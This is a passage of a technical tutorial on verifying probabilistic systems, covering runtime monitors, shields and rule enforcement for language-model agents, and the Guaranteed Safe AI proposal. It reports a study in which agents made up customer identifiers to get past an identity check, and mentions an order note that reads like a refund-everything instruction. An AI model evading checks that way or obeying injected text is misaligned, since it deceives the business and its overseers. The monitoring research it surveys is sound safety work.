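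*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) restates an earlier result on approximation that holds even for plans that receive no feedback. Even if it is guaranteed that either some plan succeeds with probability at least 0.99 or every plan succeeds with probability at most 0.01, no algorithm can always determine which is true.

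Without feedback, a plan is a list of actions, which can be arbitrarily long. After many actions, the probability of being in a given state can have enough digits to encode a long text. This makes it possible to translate the Post correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle about matching strings, into a planning problem. The planning problem can be undecidable even for small models. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote (2024) constructed a system with 7 states and 5 input symbols for which it is undecidable even though only the starting probabilities vary.

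These theorems are about finding a policy. Checking an existing policy is easier if the model is finite and the policy has finite memory, because each combination of environment state and memory content is then a state of an ordinary Markov chain, which can be model checked. But the analyst may be unable to compute how well the best possible policy would do. Gross was able to compute this for the bridges.

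The table shows what an algorithm can decide about the existence of a policy for a finite POMDP. The last three rows follow Chatterjee and colleagues.

| Is there a policy that… | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| succeeds within a fixed number of steps with probability at least p? | Yes, because there are only finitely many sequences of observations to plan for |
| succeeds with probability at least p, with no time limit? | No, even if the policy's memory has to be finite |
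| meets an omega-regular requirement with probability 1, using finite memory? | Yes, in exponential time |
| does the same with unlimited memory? | Yes for GF dock, but not for FG charger or in general |

Finite memory can still be large. For a requirement like FG charger in a model with ten states, Chatterjee and colleagues give an upper bound of 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) memory states.

The problem becomes easier if the robot regularly finds out exactly where it is. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies POMDPs in which, under every policy, the observations identify the exact state infinitely often with probability 1. For some classes of these, an algorithm can decide whether a policy meets the requirement with probability 1 by tracking only which states are possible, without their probabilities. In the warehouse, a floor marker at every hand-over could give the robot its exact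 position. The marker would also help confirm that each subtask starts inside its entry region.

### What a monitor can settle

A monitor is a program that reads the labels of a run as it happens and gives a verdict on the specification. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart introduced three verdicts in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. The verdict is "true" if every continuation of the run satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The automaton for "fetch, then deliver" already works as a monitor, with *done* for "true", *failed* for "false", and *fetch* and *deliver* for "inconclusive".

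Which verdicts the monitor can return depends on the formula's class, as described in the section on writing the requirement. The monitor can never return "false" for F dock, because the robot could still reach the dock at the next step. It can never return "true" for G ¬zone, as *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) notes for "always" formulas of this kind. For GF dock, it always returns "inconclusive".

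For some formulas, a verdict is possible at first but may become impossible during the run. Take "reach the dock before the battery first runs low, or else keep returning to the dock for ever". The verdict is "true" if the robot reaches the dock in time, but once the battery runs low first, no verdict is possible. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) analyses how far monitors can still partly verify such properties.

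A monitor that combines verdicts on the parts of a formula can also miss a verdict on the whole. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives the example F a ∨ F ¬a, which is known to be true of every run before the run starts, although neither half is. A monitor can avoid this error by rewriting the whole formula after each step, as in the construction of the automaton. Amjad and colleagues prove this method correct, provided the monitor can recognise when the remaining formula is equivalent to "true" or "false". The proof assistant Isabelle has checked all their proofs, so an analyst could move this theory from the "trusted" line of the form to "proved by machine".

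A monitor that receives only some of the labels has to account for every run that fits its observations. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives examples of faults that no monitor can detect because they leave no observable trace, and of faults that always become visible eventually but can take arbitrarily long to do so. If the robot's gripper has no sensor, for instance, a monitor may not detect a dropped parcel until the robot reaches the scales at the dock.

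Adding a deadline to the recharging rule makes it refutable, and a certificate can help to choose the deadline. In the previous section, the certificate with a margin for model error bounded the robot's average wait before returning to the charger at 146 steps from every state. The probability of waiting more than 292 steps is therefore at most 0.5, and the probability of waiting more than seven times as long, 2,044 steps, is at most 0.5⁷, or less than 0.8%. An alarm after 2,044 steps is evidence that the model is wrong, though it doesn't refute the original rule.

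### Monitors tested on learned controllers

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor the certificate itself. They use a barrier function B that is at least 1 in unsafe states, and test whether B rises on average when it should not. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it at each step by

1 + κ · (change in B).

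The monitor sets the stake κ before it measures the change in B, and keeps κ at or below 1/B so that the score can't become negative. The stake grows when B has recently been rising and drops to 0 when B has been falling. If the certificate is valid, the score is a supermartingale, so it reaches 20 in at most 5% of runs, by the same argument that gave the 1/λ bound. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run.

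Cao and colleagues tested a version of the monitor that demands more evidence early in a run, simulating 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. In two systems with valid certificates, the alarm rates from the worst starting state were 0.1% and 0%. In two with invalid certificates, the monitor raised an alarm in about 47% of runs. In one of these, added noise had invalidated the certificate, but no run became unsafe. An alarm therefore shows that the proof may no longer apply, but the robot may still be safe.

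They also tested the monitor on π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. They injected faults, such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and made each alarm lock the arm's brakes. The monitor raised an alarm in 137 of 180 faulty runs. The number of runs in which the arm left the permitted workspace fell from 83 without the brakes to 19 with them. In some cases the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. No fault-free run raised an alarm, but the paper's formula only limits the false-alarm rate to about 27%, because the monitor used a lower threshold early in each run to raise alarms sooner.

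Other monitors learn from the outcomes of earlier runs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested one that keeps learning while the robot is in use. After unannounced changes, its false-alarm rate stayed near the target of 10%. In 85.0% of pairs of one failed and one successful run, it gave the failed run the higher risk score, compared with 75.5% for a monitor that had stopped learning. These percentages measure ranking and are not detection rates. According to *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a test for deployment must also measure false alarms, missed failures and the time left to react.

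Small changes are the hardest to detect. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) used the same kind of ranking score, where guessing scores 0.5. On the smallest changes, a detector based on the size of prediction errors scored 0.44 to 0.60. The paper's detector scored 0.04 to 0.21 higher than the best alternative, except where all the detectors were near the maximum.

If each delivery has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a robot making 60 deliveries a day will have three false alarms a day on average. To keep the probability of any false alarm in a day below 5%, the operator can divide the 5% among the deliveries, as Cao and colleagues suggest. This raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 1,200, so the monitor takes longer to detect real faults.

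### Fallback controllers and shields

After an alarm, a simpler fallback controller, such as an emergency brake, can take over. The analyst has verified this controller separately, but it guarantees safety only if it takes over in a state that its proof covers. Suppose the robot drives at 2 metres per second and needs 1 metre to brake. Switching takes half a second, during which the robot travels another metre, so the switch has to begin at least 2 metres from the zone. If a wet floor doubles the braking distance, the robot needs 3 metres, and following the 2-metre rule could leave it 1 metre inside the zone.

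A shield acts earlier, by checking each action the policy proposes and replacing it if it is too risky according to the model. The safety guarantee holds for any policy, including one retrained later, as long as the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the shield may allow a dangerous action, such as driving to within 2 metres of the zone on a wet floor. A shielded policy is itself a policy, so the formulas for model error in the previous section also apply to it. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete environments.

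Neither a shield nor a fallback controller guarantees that the robot completes its task. If a shield rejects every action that leads into an aisle, the robot may wait outside indefinitely. Of the 180 faulty runs in the robot-arm tests by Cao and colleagues, 12 completed the task without the brakes and 10 with them. The researchers then used the recorded runs to correct the policy's actions. Afterwards, 101 runs completed the task and only one left the workspace. However, the corrected policy is a new version and needs its own verification.

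False alarms also lower the success bound. If an alarm ends the delivery and false alarms occur in up to 5% of deliveries, the guarantee in the form falls from 0.950 to 0.900. The analyst should therefore list the monitor and the fallback controller under "policy version" and calculate the bound for the whole system.

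## Applying the method to language-model agents and general-purpose AI

A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a large language model and executes the tool calls the model writes in reply, such as "look up order 512" or "refund 40 pounds to this card". The program adds the result of each call to the text and sends the longer text back, until the model replies with an answer instead of a call.

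Suppose the shop that owns our warehouse uses such an agent to serve customers. The agent may open an order only after identifying the customer, and a refund must go back to the original payment method.

### When the state is a text

The agent's state consists of the text so far and the contents of the shop's database. This state satisfies the Markov condition for the policy, because the model receives no other input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 pieces, and a run never returns to an earlier text because the text only grows. Testers therefore can't estimate transition probabilities by counting how often one state follows another.

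The environment is also harder to model than a warehouse floor. A robot's wheels slip at a fairly stable rate, but a customer who is refused a refund may come back with a different story. A vendor update can also change the agent's policy. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents for defence staff work, where buyers can't retrain the models they purchase. It argues that buyers can still control the interface between the agent and the systems it acts on.

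Each tool call is a record with a name, arguments and a result. Much of the verification procedure still works if the analyst writes the specification in terms of these records instead of text.

### Writing rules about tool calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a rule format with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check, and a response. In the paper's example, the event is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the language model re-examine its plan.

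The shop's first rule is about the order of calls. In LTL it is

(¬open U identified) ∨ G ¬open,

where the second half allows for an agent that never opens an order. This formula is too weak, because identifying one customer would permit the agent to open another customer's order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C whose rules can compare the result of one call with the arguments of another. Before any call that opens an order, their version of the rule requires a successful customer search, and the customer found must own the order. *MENTOR* (2026) uses LTL for the order of events, such as checking a distance and booking a train, and a constraint solver for the arguments of the calls.

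These languages can't directly express some requirements. Kekatos and colleagues consider rules about where data may reside when a file is in a folder, on a server, at a site, and this chain of locations can have any length and change during the run. They show that first-order temporal formulas cannot express such rules in general. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the example of a limit on the false-alarm rate over a rolling window, which temporal logic about past events can't state directly because the logic has no arithmetic.

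Rules about an agent's tool calls can reveal faults that are not visible in its final answer. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both runs give the same correct answer, so a test that scores only answers would pass both, but in one run the agent never retrieved any code.

Translating requirements into a formal language remains a weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated descriptions into a planning language. The output was syntactically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. In the AgentSpec experiments, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for a household robot that caught 71% of hazards. A missing rule doesn't lower the agent's compliance score, so someone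 has to compare the rules with the original requirements to find omissions.

### Enforcing a rule exactly

A program can enforce a rule about tool calls exactly, because every call passes through the runtime before it takes effect. Agent-C is one such program.

1. The model generates a call, and the runtime holds it back.
2. The runtime looks up any facts the rules refer to, such as who owns the order.
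3. It adds the call to the log of earlier calls, and a constraint solver checks whether the extended log is consistent with the rules.
4. If it is, the runtime executes the call. Otherwise the runtime discards it and has the model generate another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Unlike a shield for a robot, this check needs no model of the environment, because it uses only the calls made so far and the current contents of the database.

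Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. With open-weight models, average compliance was 38% without safeguards, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The method guarantees 100% compliance if the software is correct, so the more informative result is that enforcement didn't reduce the number of completed tasks.

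The guarantee applies only to the log. In one of the paper's rules, the agent identifies customers by email address, so the log can satisfy the rule even if an impostor supplied the address. The rule also doesn't restrict what the agent writes to the customer.

Duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions. Suppose the agent must close every file it opens. An open file doesn't violate this rule while the session continues, because the agent could still close it. If the model tries to end the session with a file open, Agent-C detects this and marks the session as ended in error, but it can't make the model generate the missing call. A rule in AgentSpec could run that call automatically, provided whoever writes the rule knows in advance what the call should be.

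The AgentSpec tests covered more varied agents. A simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category without rules and none with them, though the rules lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. A code-writing agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions. The rules flagged 333 of them, and the researchers judged 58 of those harmless. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the results show that the format can express such rules, but not how well the rules would handle hazards the researchers hadn't thought of.

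Blocking can also leave an agent stuck. In a τ-bench study described by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents made up customer identifiers to get past the identity check, and tried new ones when those failed. The study used two open-weight models, and nobody has replicated its figures. Agent-C's better results on the same benchmark may come from regenerating forbidden calls instead of only blocking them, but the two studies also differ in their models and rules.

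According to Dantas and colleagues, *VeriGuard* (2025) generates a program defining the permitted behaviour and proves that the program meets its requirements, both before the agent is deployed. It then uses the program to check the agent's actions.

### Predicting violations from a fitted Markov chain

For some rules, checking only the next action detects a violation too late to prevent it. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. By the end of the tenth minute, it may be too far away to get back in time. In *ProbGuard*, earlier titled Pro2Guard, Wang and Wei (2025) try to predict such violations.

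1. Experts choose a few yes/no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is one state of the model.
2. The researchers run the agent 30 times and count the transitions. In the stove example, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of 0.168.
3. They add 1 to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible, so that the model doesn't treat unobserved transitions as impossible.
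4. While the agent works, the monitor uses the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state. If this falls below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its text.

The table gives the results for simulated household tasks, where the agent used the small model GPT-4o-mini.

| Response to a predicted violation | θ | Unsafe | Completed |
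|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevents most violations, but also keeps the agent from completing most of its work. Issuing a warning instead lets the agent complete more of its work, though about one task in seven is still unsafe.

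Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on a driving system that doesn't use a language model. With θ at 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs. Its average warning times in seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, and three were under a second. The longest average warning, 38.66 seconds, came with θ at 0.7, but at that setting the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run, so its alarms couldn't distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones.

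The probabilities behind these alarms are estimates with no useful confidence level. For the household tasks, Wang and Wei calculate that they would need between 530 and 100,000 runs, depending on the task, to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. They used 30, and state that they were testing whether the warnings are useful rather than certifying the model.

With so little data, step 3 can dominate the result. Suppose the agent was in some state 30 times and never went from there to an unsafe state, and the experts consider four transitions possible, including the unsafe one. The model gives the unsafe transition a probability of 1/34. For a task that passes through this state 20 times, the predicted probability of a violation is 45%. Without step 3, it would be 0. Wang and Wei left this step out for the driving system because, with it, the guarantee would have required an impractical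 amount of data.

The chain also leaves out most of the history. Suppose half the time when the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, the user has just asked it to fetch a parcel from the porch. The robot leaves with probability 0.6 if it has been asked and 0.02 if it hasn't, but the chain gives 0.31 in both cases. Adding the fact "errand pending" would correct this, but each new fact can double the number of states, and 20 facts allow over a million. Wang and Wei name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their results, and note that the confidence calculation doesn't cover a poor choice of facts.

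The monitor's warnings also add text that was in none of the original runs, so after the first warning the agent may behave differently and the fitted probabilities may no longer apply.

### Splitting, bounding and combining

Repeated trials carry over best, because they need no environment model. If the shop draws 299 sessions at random from its real traffic and finds no violation, it can report a compliance probability of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. The result holds only for that mix of customers and that version of the model, so it no longer applies if the vendor updates the model or customers find a new way to trick the agent.

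The analyst could split the shop's task into three subtasks: identifying the customer, finding the order and issuing the refund. The entry region is harder to handle because it is now a set of texts. One text might contain an order note that reads like an instruction to refund everything, and a bound that holds from every entry state would have to cover that text. The shop can avoid this by starting each subtask with a fresh text and passing on only the customer number, order number and amount. The entry region is then a set of records that a program can check. The problem returns if the hand-over includes a free-text field.

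The same model performs all three subtasks, so one misunderstanding could affect them all. The analyst should therefore add the failure probabilities estimated from trials, as with the heavy parcels, instead of multiplying the success rates. If each subtask fails at most 1% of the time, all three succeed at least 97% of the time.

Long tasks need very reliable steps. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while software tasks can take hundreds. If each action is correct with probability at least 0.999, whatever came before it, the probability that every action is correct is at least 0.970 for 30 actions and 0.606 for 500.

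A supermartingale certificate requires the expected value of a function after each step, which nobody can compute over all the texts a language model might generate. The analyst can instead treat the model's output as an arbitrary choice and verify the fixed workflow around it. Dantas and colleagues describe a tool, AgentProof, that checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 workflows its developers checked, 55% violated a rule about human approval. A proof of this kind can cover any output the model might produce, but it can't show that the agent ever finishes, because it must allow for a model that repeats the same harmless call forever. For the same reason, it can't establish requirements such as "every complaint eventually gets an answer" unless the analyst assumes something about the model.

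The correction for model error gives no useful result for a fitted chain that omits relevant history. In the kitchen example, the true probability of leaving after a request is 0.6, but the chain gives 0.31, so the error is at least 0.29. With an error of 0.29, the formula from the section on model errors allows the satisfaction probability to change by 0.97 over ten steps.

Robots controlled by vision-language-action models, such as the π0.5 network from the previous section, are an intermediate case. Their networks are as hard to model as a chatbot's, but sensors can measure the arm's position, so Cao and colleagues could monitor π0.5, although they did not prove a success bound for it.

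### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs of this kind to AI systems in general, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The first two correspond to the environment model and the temporal specification used so far, and the verifier could be a model checker or a program that finds and checks certificates.

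Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a formal safety proof applies only to the model of the world it uses, and that no adequate model of the physical and social world is available. For instance, proving that an AI's advice can't contribute to an epidemic would require predicting how cells and people behave.

For the warehouse robot, a model error of 0.001 per step more than halved the guarantee for one long delivery. Such calculations show how accurate a model of a larger domain would have to be, but they don't show that an adequate model is impossible.

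One reply to Dickson is to verify AI systems only in narrow domains. The technical evidence supports this where the dynamics are known, as with the racing car or the small systems that Badings and colleagues certified at 0.999999. However, a general-purpose assistant can receive requests from any domain, so narrow proofs are enough only if something reliably prevents the assistant from acting outside the domains they cover.

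Another reply is that a model can be conservative instead of accurate, if it includes everything that could happen. Interval models and limits on disturbances work this way. The guarantee still fails if real behaviour exceeds the limits, as when Wang, Chen and colleagues put oil on their robot's wheel. Wider limits make this less likely, but then the analyst can prove less. If a customer may write anything and the language model may reply with anything, the analyst can prove little beyond rules about the interface.

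The third reply is to prove properties of the interfaces, and Agent-C shows that exact enforcement is already possible there. However, a permitted action can still do harm. For example, an agent that is allowed to send emails could send a misleading one, which a rule about tool calls can't detect. Kekatos and colleagues therefore treat the meaning of texts as a separate aspect of the specification. If a classifier has to assess that meaning, its errors affect the guarantee in the same way as the robot's wrong labels.

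Dantas and colleagues found no approach that is sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the requirements while keeping the agent useful. This finding describes the current state of the field and doesn't settle what better models could achieve. More direct evidence would come from proving a bound for a system in a real, narrow domain and comparing that bound with the failures recorded in operation. Gross's bridge study could not provide this evidence because its transition probabilities were artificial.

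The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research in this direction through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose founding director is Dalrymple. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to check the actions of other AI systems in particular applications. This plan therefore relies on the narrow-domain reply. Abate and Ichtchenko acknowledge that the programme partly funded the 2026 completeness theorem for requirements without end. The theorem strengthens the verifier, but it assumes that the Markov chain is already known, so it doesn't answer Dickson's objection about the world model.
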